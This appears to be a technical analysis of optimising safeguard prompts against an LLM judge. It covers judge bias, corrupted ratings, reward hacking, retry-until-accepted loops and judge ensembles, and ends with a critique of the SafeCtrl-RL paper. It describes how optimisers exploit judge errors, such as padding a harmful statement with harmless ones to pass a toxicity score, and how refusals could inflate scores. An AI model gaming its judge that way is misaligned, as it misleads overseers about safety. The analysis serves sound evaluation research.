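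Some of the scatter comes from real differences in quality between answers written under the same prompt. Suppose the answers and the judge each contribute half of the variance of 0.04. Scoring every answer twice would cut the variance to 0.03. The controller would then need 144 answers per prompt instead of 192, but 288 scores instead of 192. If answers are easy to generate, it is better to score a new one than to rescore an old one.

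When a judge only passes or fails answers, its mistakes also slow learning by shrinking the measured gap between prompts. In the earlier example, 94% of the balanced prompt's answers and 90% of the permissive prompt's were safe. With a perfect judge, the controller would need about 350 ratings of each prompt to tell them apart. If the judge passes 90% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones, the pass rates are 84.9% and 81.5%. The gap falls from 4 points to 3.4, the verdicts vary more, and the controller needs about 930 ratings of each prompt. The ranking stays correct only because the judge makes mistakes at the same rates under both prompts. If it passed 40% of the permissive prompt's unsafe answers, that prompt's pass rate would be 85%, just above the balanced prompt's.

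### Bias that differs between prompts

Suppose the judge overrates the worse of the two original prompts by 0.07, perhaps because that prompt produces longer answers. This raises the worse prompt's average rating from 0.76 to 0.83, above the better prompt's 0.80. The controller settles on the worse prompt and loses 0.04 on every request, or 4,000 over 100,000 requests, compared with a total loss of about 8 from noise. More ratings strengthen the evidence for the wrong prompt because they don't remove the bias. After 10,000 ratings of each prompt, the 0.03 gap in average ratings is more than ten standard errors.

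A regret guarantee offers no protection here. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, used LinUCB to choose which language model should answer a query, and proved that regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes that average feedback is a linear function of the context, $x^{\top}\theta_a$, with noise that averages to zero, and it measures regret in that same feedback. Suppose a judge adds a bias that is also linear in the context, $x^{\top}\beta_a$. The average feedback becomes

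$$x^{\top}(\theta_a + \beta_a),$$

which satisfies every assumption about the feedback. The theorem still holds, but it now guarantees that the controller finds the judge's favourite.

There is a limit to the damage. Let $\mu(a)$ be a prompt's true average and $b(a)$ the judge's bias on it. If $\hat a$ is the prompt with the highest judged average and $a^{*}$ the best prompt, then $\mu(\hat a) + b(\hat a) \ge \mu(a^{*}) + b(a^{*})$, and therefore

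$$\mu(a^{*}) - \mu(\hat a) \;\le\; b(\hat a) - b(a^{*}).$$

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same inequality for a planner that decides how many answers to sample, from which models, and how often to check them. Errors affect the planner's choice only when they differ between options. In one test, the planner's largest error in predicting success averaged 11.1 percentage points, but the plans it chose fell only 0.54 points short of the best ones because most of the error was common to all the options.

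A judge that adds 0.07 to every prompt's score leaves the ranking intact, but a constant bias can change the result when the operator compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the minimum safety level is 0.93 and the judge overrates every prompt's safety by 0.04, the permissive prompt passes with a score of 0.94 although its true safety is 0.90.

The controller's model of the rewards can cause a similar lasting error, even with a perfect judge. When the description of a request misses a difference that affects the reward, LinUCB fits one compromise estimate to both kinds of request. This is called *misspecification*. If the best linear prediction for each prompt can be wrong by up to 0.03, the controller may misrank two prompts whose true values differ by up to 0.06, and it can lose up to that much reward on every such request, however long it runs.

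### Manipulated ratings

Bias of this kind affects every request. An attacker who submits fake ratings may affect only a few, and Lykouris and colleagues studied this case with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. In their model, an adversary looks at each round's rewards and may change them before the learner sees one. The *corruption budget* $C$ limits the total change:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \big|\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)\big| \;\le\; C,$$

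where $r_t(a)$ is the original reward and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the altered one. Changing one rating from 1 to 0 uses up 1 unit of the budget, and nudging one by 0.07 uses up 0.07.

A small budget can do lasting damage because standard bandits rely heavily on a few early observations. With the simple margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the earlier example, an attacker who turns the first 20 ratings of the best prompt into zeros reduces its average plus margin to 0.22. The other prompt's true average is 0.76, so the controller will normally keep choosing that one. Working versions of the rule widen the margin slowly over time, so the best prompt eventually gets tried again. However, Lykouris and colleagues show that an attacker can make a closely related learner permanently discard the best arm by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to only $\log T$.

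Their defence runs several copies of the learner side by side and sends each request to one of them at random. The fastest copy handles most requests and reaches a decision early. The slower ones handle few requests and use wider margins. A copy that receives 1% of requests also receives about 1% of the corruption, so 500 fake ratings become about five. When a slower copy rules out a prompt, the faster copies have to drop it too. Up to a logarithmic factor, the expected regret is at most of the order of

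$$\sum_{a \ne a^{*}} \frac{KC + \log T}{\Delta(a)},$$

where $K$ is the number of arms and $\Delta(a)$ the gap between arm $a$ and the best one. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that regret must grow in proportion to $C$ for any learner that keeps logarithmic regret on clean data. They count regret in the altered rewards, but switching to the original ones changes the total by at most $2C$.

This bound is useful against an attack of fixed size. A batch of 500 fake ratings has a budget of at most 500 however many requests the service handles, so the loss per request shrinks as traffic grows. With a steady bias, the budget grows with traffic. A judge that overrates one prompt by 0.07 on every request has $C = 0.07T$, which is 7,000 over 100,000 requests. Dividing by the gap of 0.04 gives 175,000. The controller would lose only 4,000 by using the worse prompt every time, so the bound holds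 but is too loose to be useful.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) studies the same problem, again with a learner that does not know $C$ and an attacker who can react to the learner's past choices. Any guarantee that grows in proportion to $C$ has the same weakness against a permanently biased judge.

### The winner looks better than it is

Unbiased ratings can still mislead a controller that picks the prompt with the highest average rating from a large pool. Suppose a pool has 90 equally good prompts, the same number that Zhang and colleagues used, and each prompt is rated 50 times with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each average then has a standard error of 0.028. The highest of the 90 averages is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner's score is about 0.07 too high.

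Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound this effect for a program that picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers. If the errors have variance $v$ and large errors are about as rare as under a normal curve, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

plus any offset that all the candidates share. The argument works equally well for $K$ prompt averages, and here it gives 0.085. Enlarging the pool from 90 prompts to 900 raises the bound only to 0.104, whereas four times as many ratings per prompt would halve it.

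If all the prompts are equally good, picking one with lucky ratings doesn't harm users, and only the reported score is wrong. But if the operator sets a cut-off, lucky ratings can let through prompts whose true safety is below it. Suppose all 90 prompts have a true safety of 0.90, and the operator keeps those that average at least 0.93 over 50 ratings. Each prompt has about a 14% chance of passing, so around 13 will pass although none should. The operator can guard against this by requiring the average minus a margin of error to reach 0.93, or by rating the chosen prompt again on new answers. A bandit that keeps learning collects those new ratings anyway, so its estimate for the chosen prompt drifts back down, but the estimate stays inflated if the operator freezes the controller after a short trial.

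Selection magnifies bias as well. Suppose the judge's bias varies across the 90 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03. The judge then overrates the prompt it rates highest by about 0.07, even after unlimited ratings. A larger pool may contain a better prompt, but it is also more likely to contain one that the judge badly overrates.

### Retrying until the judge accepts

A system can also use the judge as a filter, generating new answers until one passes. Suppose that on a difficult request only 20% of the model's answers are safe, and that the judge passes 90% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes 18 safe ones and 4 unsafe ones, so about 18% of the accepted answers are unsafe even though the judge looks quite accurate.

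Iyengar gives the general formula. Let $p$ be the share of safe answers, $\tau$ the share of safe answers that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of unsafe answers that it passes. A single try is accepted with probability $A = \tau p + f(1-p)$. With up to $N$ independent tries, the system sends a safe answer with probability

$$\frac{\tau p}{A}\,\big[1-(1-A)^N\big].$$

More tries push the bracket towards 1, but the fraction in front stays at 0.82.

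| Tries allowed | Sends a safe answer | Sends an unsafe answer | Sends no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 3 | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| 30 | 82% | 18% | under 0.1% |

Retrying turns refusals into answers, most of them safe, but it also more than quadruples the number of unsafe answers that reach users.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in programming tasks. They let models retry until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program against a much larger set. However many times a model retried, its accuracy could not exceed the share of its passing programs that were correct. Later tries were also more likely to produce a false pass, because models passed the easy tasks early and the later tries were mostly on hard ones.

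Suppose half of all requests are easy, with 95% of answers safe, and half are as hard as the request above. Among accepted answers, 3.9% are unsafe on the first try, 10.7% on the second and 16.1% on the third. If an unsafe answer does ten times as much harm as a safe one does good, the system should stop after the first try, because the second produces only about eight safe answers for each unsafe one. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on real programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models, even with free computation. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. Their evidence comes only from code, where a program either passes or fails, but the arithmetic of false acceptances is the same for safety.

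The error rates $\tau$ and $f$ depend on which model writes the answers. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed one benchmark's ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are harder to catch. Reward models showed a similar effect at a fixed threshold, but the effect disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each model. An operator who changes the safeguard prompt should therefore measure the judge's error rates again, because the new prompt may also change what the unsafe answers look like.

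### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a score is open to exploitation. Call any rule for choosing actions a *policy*, and let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy score and true value under policy $\pi$. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

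$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A learner that moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises its score but makes the outcome worse, as with the two prompts whose judged averages are 0.80 and 0.83.

A proxy can leave things out without being hackable. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house whose attic, bedroom and kitchen matter equally. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, even though it omits the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

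How demanding this condition is depends on the set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learner can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction, as it can when training a model's weights, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does or scores them all the same. They also prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, some imperfect proxy is unhackable. This second result is encouraging for a controller with a fixed pool of prompts, but it shows only that such a proxy exists, and an operator's actual judge may not be one.

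A controller that mixes prompts also loses part of this advantage. Suppose three prompts have true averages of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.60, and the judge scores them 0.82, 0.79 and 0.78. The order is right, so no two prompts form a hackable pair. But using the first and third prompts half the time each gives a judged average of 0.80 and a true average of 0.70, so the judge ranks this mixture above the second prompt even though the second prompt is better. A controller that only maximises the judge's score would still pick the first prompt, but one that mixes prompts to meet an average safety requirement could end up with this worse mixture.

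Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if maximising it leads to less true reward than the starting policy earned. For a prompt controller, the natural starting policy is the prompt already in use. Suppose that prompt has a true average of 0.70, and a biased judge leads the controller to one that averages 0.76. The service has improved, even though a prompt averaging 0.80 was available. This would not count as hacking under the second definition, although the judge is hackable under the first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the second definition and proves that its corrected reward will not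 leave the system worse than it began. This guarantee is weaker than finding the best policy, but it is probably closer to what an operator needs first.

### Optimising weights, outputs and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a judge's score: training the model's weights, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and revising a prompt that the system will reuse. All three can exploit the same error in the judge. If the judge overrates long answers, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the longest answers, and revision can add a request for more detail to the prompt.

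Wahi measures how far each method moves the system from its starting point with the *KL divergence* $d$, which is zero when the system gives the same answers with the same probabilities and grows as it favours answers that used to be rare. Keeping the best of $n$ answers has a known limit,

$$d \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 0.64 for four answers and 1.84 for sixteen.

A limit on $d$ also limits how much the judge's average overestimate can change. If the error on any single answer lies within a range of width $M$, the change is at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. For errors between −0.1 and 0.1, $M$ is 0.2, so the bound is 0.11 for the best of four answers and 0.19 for the best of sixteen. The bound for sixteen barely restricts the change, since no method could change the average by more than 0.2 anyway. There is no such formula for prompts. An operator can cap a prompt's length or the number of edits,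 but one added line may change the model's behaviour more than a page of other lines.

A method that stays closer to the starting model is not necessarily safer, because the damage depends on whether the change favours answers that the judge overrates, not only on how far the model moves. In a simple example from Wahi, a model gives three worthless answers with equal probability, and the judge wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One method changes the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a large move ($d = 0.280$) that lowers the judge's average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. Another changes them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a much smaller move ($d = 0.013$) that raises the overestimate to 0.40.

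Wahi also worked through a model with five possible answers and a starting true average value of 0.31. When the judge overrated rare, poor answers, keeping the judge's best of $n$ answers at first raised the true value to about 0.68. Larger $n$ selected the overrated answers more often, and the true value fell towards 0.10. A method meant to resemble limited prompting could shift the probabilities only in one fixed pattern, so it could not concentrate on the rare answers, and the true value ended at 0.60. But when the judge overrated an answer that was already common, the same method reduced the true value to 0.04 while the judged score rose to 0.87. The probabilities are constructed, not measured from a language model, but they show that restricting a prompt protects against the overrating of rare answers and may not protect against the overrating of common ones.

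### What a small fixed pool protects against

Wahi describes a production system that wrote a prompt full of phrases that the judge scored highly. A controller that chooses among three fixed prompts cannot do this. People can read every prompt in the pool and test the answers it produces. The loss from bias is also no greater than the largest difference in bias between any two of the prompts, which an operator can estimate before deployment.

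The pool gives no protection if one of its prompts already benefits from the judge's errors. It also doesn't help when the system retries answers, because the filter can let an unsafe answer through under any prompt.

Using context lets a controller match prompts to requests, but it can also lead the controller to choose a worse prompt wherever the judge overrates it. Suppose one prompt has a true average score of 0.80 on every kind of request and another has 0.76. The judge overrates the second prompt by 0.07 on medical questions and underrates it by 0.07 on everything else. If the two kinds of request are equally common, these biases cancel, and a controller that ignores context correctly chooses the first prompt. A contextual controller uses the second prompt on medical questions, where the judge scores it at 0.83, and loses 0.04 each time. Three prompts and ten kinds of request already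 allow 59,049 different policies, so testing each prompt's overall average is not enough.

### When several judges help

Different judges may make different mistakes, so an operator could average their scores. Afrin and Shihab show how much this helps. If each of $J$ judges has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

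$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging four judges with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.2 to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.158, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.141. The *effective number* of judges, $J/[1+(J-1)\rho]$ for $J$ judges with error correlation $\rho$, is 1.6 for this panel and stays below 2 however many judges are added. In a test with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

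Disagreement among judges can warn the operator only of errors that the judges do not share. If every judge overrates long answers by 0.05, they agree with one another, and their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were better by 0.05. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these two cases. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or questions with known answers.

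Some shared errors are harmless. If all the judges are too harsh on every answer to medical questions, the ranking of answers to the same question does not change. For a controller that sees only one answer per request, this harshness adds noise unless the description of the request captures the topic. An error tied to the answers, such as a shared preference for longer ones, is more dangerous because a safeguard prompt can change how often it occurs.

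Majority voting can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. According to Iyengar's analysis, if the system can retry indefinitely, this happens when extra votes increase the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Iyengar tested this with verdicts from eight language-model judges, drawing one at random for each vote. On the MATH-500 benchmark, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, and the final success rate barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points.

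Averaging judges' scores helped slightly in Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematical word problems. When choosing among several sampled answers, a panel of five judges picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). The chosen answer's score was also less inflated. More complex ways of combining the judges did not clearly beat the plain average. The test used only 120 problems and a small model that solved 3% of them in a single try, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

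### Correcting the judge with human labels

An operator can keep the cheap judge and use a few human labels to measure its errors. For each prompt, the corrected average is

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{average judge score} + \text{average of (human score} - \text{judge score)}.$$

The first average covers all the answers, and the second covers only those that people have labelled. In the running example, the labels would show that the judge overrates the worse prompt by about 0.07, and the correction would bring that prompt's average from 0.83 back to 0.76.

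The number of human labels needed depends on how closely the judge's scores track human scores. If the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 48 labels per prompt are enough to detect the true gap of 0.04, provided the judge has scored enough answers for its average to be precise. Human scores alone, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would require about 190 labels per prompt. If the differences vary as much as the human scores do, using the judge doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

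Iyengar's method, SPLIT, applies a related idea to sampling and checking answers. It uses a small labelled trial, usually of 8 to 64 answers per task, to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, then chooses the plan with the highest predicted success. On new tasks, its plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best available, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

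These experiments also show that using one correction for every question can make predictions inaccurate. On GPQA, SPLIT with one pair of error rates for all questions predicted that using nine judge calls instead of one would add 10.0 points when the system could sample 64 answers, but the actual gain was 4.8. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, and a version that accounted for this variation predicted a gain of 4.6 points. A contextual controller would similarly need separate corrections for different kinds of request, which multiplies the number of labels needed.

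SPLIT's labels came from answer keys and program tests, which are seldom available for safety. Human labels are inconsistent, as the disagreements among the Safe RLHF annotators showed. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the reference labels looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, so an operator may blame the judges for the raters' inconsistency. Two references with independent errors would solve this, because only the judges' error appears in both comparisons. But independence is difficult to check. When Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families as references, the models' rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematical problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where they tended to prefer opposite answers.

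A formal guarantee takes many more labels than a useful estimate does. Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that bounds how much the judge overstates the chosen answer, but with 80 labelled pairs of answers the bound was too loose to exclude anything. They estimate that it would take about 100,000 pairs to make it precise.

SPLIT collects its labels before it makes its plan, but with a bandit that keeps learning, the operator has to decide which answers to label as the bandit's choices change. Labelling a random 1% of traffic works poorly because it yields few labels for rarely used prompts. If the controller uses one prompt for 95% of 10,000 requests, people would label about 95 of that prompt's answers and only 5 from the alternative. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in the judge's errors, the estimate of its bias on the alternative would have a standard error of 0.045, which is larger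 than the gap the operator wants to detect. The operator should set a number of labels for each prompt and collect extra labels for prompts whose corrected averages are close.

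## Experiment: a learner that revises the prompt until the judge is satisfied

SafeCtrl-RL, which Orme and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University published in May 2026, rewrites the system prompt and retries until a judge accepts the answer. A controller trained by reinforcement learning decides how to rewrite the prompt. In the experiments, the loop greatly raised the judge's scores for four small models. The evidence that the trained controller adds anything to the loop is much weaker, and no evaluator outside the loop checked whether the answers were safer.

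### One request through the loop

The paper illustrates the loop with the question "How do I make a bomb?" The scores below are invented. With the chosen settings, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 10$, the product reward for quality $q$ and safety $s$ is

$$r = q^{6}s^{4}.$$

1. The model answers without any safeguard and gives instructions. The judge scores the answer 0.95 for quality and 0.20 for safety. Because 0.20 is below the safety gate of 0.8, the reward is zero.
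2. The program stores the prompt, the request, the answer and the scores, and condenses this record into 36 numbers. From these numbers, the controller picks one of eleven recipes for writing the next system prompt.
3. A language model follows the recipe and writes a new system prompt. The original model tries again and produces a rambling warning about explosives, with a quality of 0.80 and a safety of 1. The reward is 0.26.
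4. The controller picks another recipe, and the new prompt leads to a short refusal that gives a reason. Quality is 0.99, safety is 1 and the reward is 0.94. This is above the stopping threshold of 0.9, so the loop ends.

At this sharpness, the loop accepts only answers that the judge scores as almost perfect. If quality and safety are both 0.98, the reward is 0.82 and the loop continues. If both are 0.99, the reward is 0.90 and the loop stops.

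The loop also stops after a maximum number of revisions and returns the last answer, even if it fails the gate. For DialoGPT, one of the four models, the final answers had a mean score of 0.647. With that mean, at most 72% of them can have reached the gate's threshold of 0.9, so at least 28% failed the gate.

### What the controller chooses

Each of the eleven actions is a way of using past attempts to write the next prompt.

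| Recipe | What the prompt-writing model works from |
|---|---|
| Minimal | The request and the latest feedback, without history |
| Raw history | All earlier prompts, answers and scores |
| AI summary only | A machine-written summary of the history |
| AI enhanced | The full history and a summary |
| Progressive summary | A running summary, extended at fixed intervals |
| Hybrid | Increasingly detailed prompts as revisions continue |
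| Best-worst-recent | The best, worst and latest prompts |
| Performance tiered | Attempts grouped by high, medium and low scores |
| Trajectory focused | How prompts and scores changed over time |
| Contrast learning | A comparison of the best and worst prompts |
| Adaptive performance | An approach that changes with current scores |

A language model writes these prompts during use, so nobody can check them in advance as they could with a fixed pool. Several recipes also show that model which prompts scored well, so it can learn whatever happens to raise the judge's scores. Orme and colleagues name Gemini 2.0 Flash, their judge, as an example of a model that could write the summaries. The same model would then grade the answers and help write the prompts used to produce them.

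### What the controller sees

The 36 numbers fall into nine groups.

| Group | Count | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training progress | 5 | Share of harm categories completed |
| Scores | 6 | Recent average, spread and trend |
| Record of the recipes | 4 | Best average score, how evenly the controller has used them |
| Current request | 4 | Revisions used, best reward so far |
| Harm category | 5 | Number and average length of its prompts |
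| Risk | 3 | Risk weight of the category, recent errors |
| Exploration | 3 | Exploration rate, whether scores have settled |
| Wording | 2 | Share of certain keywords present |
| Fingerprint | 4 | Numbers computed from the request's text |

Most of these numbers track the progress of the optimisation. The few that describe the request are a harm category, some keyword counts and a fingerprint, which would not reliably distinguish a question about capturing a person from one about capturing a moment. The score features use the combined reward, so they don't show the controller whether the last answer fell short on safety or on quality. The record of the recipes includes the best average score but not which recipe achieved it.

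In the paper's sample snapshot, the request comes from the suicide and self-harm category, recent rewards average 0.107, and the trend is slightly downwards. The controller can infer from this that the current approach is failing, but it can only learn which recipe would do better through training.

### How the controller learns

The controller is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the value $Q$ of each action. It takes the 36 numbers and returns eleven estimates, one for each recipe. Its three hidden layers have 512, 512 and 256 units.

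After each attempt, the program stores the state, the recipe, the reward and the next state in a memory that holds 100,000 records. The network trains on random batches of 256 records from this memory so that it doesn't learn only from its latest few requests. Each batch moves its estimates towards the values that the formula for $Q$ gives. During the first half of training, the share of random choices falls steadily to 10%. After training, the frozen controller always picks the recipe with the highest estimate.

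The published settings omit the discount factor, and the length of training also needs explaining. One call to the judge takes 20.4 seconds, so five million training steps would take more than three years if the calls ran one after another. Orme and colleagues must have run many calls in parallel or reused stored scores, and one of the 36 numbers measures how full a cache of up to 2,000 entries is. If training reused scores, the controller learned from far fewer than five million different answers.

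They also don't say whether they kept the test requests out of training. Overlap would matter because the fingerprint could let the network recognise a request it had trained on.

### A large rise on a stretched scale

Two of the four test models, BlackSheep and Evil-Alpaca, are "uncensored" and have about three billion parameters each. The third is a fine-tuned copy of DialoGPT, a conversational model from 2020, and the fourth is a fine-tuned copy of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The test set had 600 requests, 50 from each of twelve harm categories ranging from violent crime to rudeness. Every method received the same requests, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only judge.

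| Method | BlackSheep | DialoGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | Evil-Alpaca | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.193 | 0.287 | 0.290 | 0.451 | 0.305 |
| Minimal recipe | 0.867 | 0.589 | 0.777 | 0.932 | 0.791 |
| Progressive summary | 0.872 | 0.477 | 0.879 | 0.944 | 0.793 |
| Raw history | 0.935 | 0.567 | 0.781 | 0.945 | 0.807 |
| SafeCtrl-RL | 0.833 | 0.647 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.818 |

SafeCtrl-RL raised the mean reward from 0.305 to 0.818. The reward's high sharpness exaggerates changes in quality and safety. If all answers were perfectly safe and had the same quality, raising that quality from 0.82 to 0.97 would produce the whole gain. With perfect quality, raising safety from 0.74 to 0.95 would also produce it.

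Orme and colleagues conclude that the method improves both safety and quality, but they report only the combined score. That score doesn't show how much of the gain came from safety, or what share of the final answers was safe.

The loop did far better than fixed prompts that allow only one or two attempts. The team tried eleven of these, including a brief reminder, examples of good answers and an instruction to consider other people's perspectives. The fixed prompts' mean scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.471. But the loop has several chances to satisfy the judge that will later grade it, so a fair comparison would give the fixed prompts as many chances.

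Plain retrying might achieve much of the gain. Suppose every answer without a safeguard scores either 0 or 1, and 30.5% score 1, which matches the observed mean. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would score 1 in 84% of cases, giving a mean slightly above SafeCtrl-RL's. Real attempts are not independent, because an uncensored model will comply with some requests nearly every time. The true figure would therefore be lower, but we can't tell by how much without a plain-retry baseline.

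The comparison with five published methods for optimising prompts is also weak evidence. The best of them, OPRO, averaged 0.342, and the other four did worse than no safeguard. On DialoGPT, all five scored below 0.09, while the unprotected model scored 0.287. The methods were probably not suited to the task as the team set it up. Orme and colleagues credit the raw-history recipe to the same paper as OPRO, but it averaged 0.807 inside the loop, so most of the difference seems to come from the loop and its live scores.

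### What the trained choice adds

Comparing SafeCtrl-RL with the same loop using one fixed recipe isolates the controller's contribution. Raw history, the best fixed recipe on average, came within 0.011 of SafeCtrl-RL. Even the minimal recipe, which uses no history, achieved 95% of SafeCtrl-RL's gain over the unprotected models.

The average lead is small, but results differ widely between models. Nine of the eleven fixed recipes beat the controller on BlackSheep, where raw history and hybrid both scored 0.935 and the controller scored 0.833. Seven beat it on Evil-Alpaca. The controller came first on DialoGPT by 0.058 and on DeepSeek-R1 by 0.019.

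An operator usually knows which model is running and could choose the best recipe for it. Doing this for each of the four models gives a mean of 0.837, higher than the controller's 0.818. The 0.837 is slightly inflated because each winner is picked after seeing the results, but the comparison shows that the experiment does not establish a need to choose recipes one at a time within a request. The experiment supports the simpler conclusion that different models suit different recipes. The paper also lacks a controller that picks recipes at random, which would be another useful baseline.

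The lead of 0.011 also comes without a confidence interval or repeated training runs. If the scores are independent and most are close to 0 or 1, as a sharpness of 10 makes likely, the lead's standard error is about 0.011, as large as the lead itself, even without counting differences between training runs. The error would be smaller if the two methods tended to succeed on the same requests, but the published averages don't show whether they did.

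A second experiment in the paper gives some idea of how much the results vary. On another sample of requests, SafeCtrl-RL scored 0.910 on BlackSheep instead of 0.833, and 0.793 on DeepSeek-R1 instead of 0.898. The scores for all four models differed between the two experiments by 0.07 to 0.11. The second experiment recorded the best answer in each loop instead of the last, but this cannot explain why two of the models scored lower.

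The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ raises a similar concern. Orme and colleagues tried combinations of the two on BlackSheep and kept the one with the highest score, 0.833. The runner-up among the high-sharpness settings they discuss, with $\alpha = 0.2$, scored 0.822. The same answer earns a different score at each value of $\beta$, so these scores are comparable only if every setting was scored with the same formula, and the paper does not specify a common one. The 0.833 is also the BlackSheep result in the main comparison, so they tuned and tested the method on the same model.

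The controller has a clearer advantage in the number of revisions, averaging about 3.7 while most fixed recipes needed 4.5 to 5.2. Fewer revisions did not always mean a shorter wait. In a small timing test, the controller took 89.3 seconds per answer, compared with 80.0 for the minimal recipe, 89.2 for hybrid and 129.4 for AI enhanced. The judge took most of that time, and running the controller added only four to five seconds. The team mentions early results with small local judges that cut each round to under a second, but a different judge could also change which answers the loop accepts.

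### One judge with three jobs

Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the reward during training, determined when the loop stopped and gave the final scores, so any consistent mistake it makes can affect all three. If it overrates a certain kind of unsafe answer, the controller learns to produce that kind, the loop stops when one appears, and the final score counts it as a success.

The judge's grading method allows such mistakes. Its safety score starts from the toxicity metric in DeepEval, a software library for evaluating language models. According to the current documentation page, DeepEval's *Toxicity*, a language model extracts the opinions in an answer and calculates the share that are not toxic. Toxic opinions are insults, mockery, hate, dismissive remarks and threats. By this definition, polite instructions for making a poison could get the top score of 1.

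Orme and colleagues added their own grading prompts for dangers such as weapons, self-harm and privacy violations. These should catch the poison, but if they use the same formula, based on the share of harmless statements, a harmful statement could still pass in a longer answer with more harmless ones. One harmful statement among forty would give a safety score of 0.975. With perfect quality, the reward would be 0.904, which is enough to end the loop.

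Refusals are a problem for the quality score because it includes answer relevance. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, calculates answer relevance as the share of statements relevant to the request. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a company that makes evaluation software, recommends scoring a refusal as not relevant and counting refusals separately, because otherwise the relevance score rises as a model becomes more cautious.

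That advice is hard to apply to SafeCtrl-RL, because a low relevance score would stop it from ever accepting a correct refusal. In the paper's bomb example, the loop ends with a refusal, so the judge must have given that refusal a high quality score. A judge that scores refusals this highly might also accept "I can't help with that" in reply to a harmless question. All 600 test requests came from harm categories, and the paper reports no separate results for harmless ones. A system that refused everything could therefore have done very well on this test, even though over-refusal was one of the two faults that a controller was supposed to reduce.

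Orme and colleagues acknowledge that testing with a single judge cannot show whether the method would work with others. They kept the judge constant to isolate the effect of the controller, and argue that the limitation does not affect their comparison between methods. Their argument holds for the scores, which would not have been comparable if the judge had changed halfway. But the methods differ in how well they exploit feedback, so the one with the highest score may be better at producing good answers or better at finding the judge's errors, and keeping the judge constant does not show which.

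They also acknowledge that they tested only four families of models, most of them poorly aligned, and do not know how the loop would behave with a model that already has thorough safety training. Such a model would produce fewer unsafe answers to fix, so the loop would probably help less, but it would still take extra time and could still cause unnecessary refusals.

### The retention test

Orme and colleagues also examined whether the improvement lasts after the safeguard is removed. They call the method "inference-time behavioural unlearning", which could mislead because unlearning normally involves changing a model. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, describe the aim of unlearning as removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. SafeCtrl-RL does not change the model's weights, so any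 lasting effect has to come from the text the model reads.

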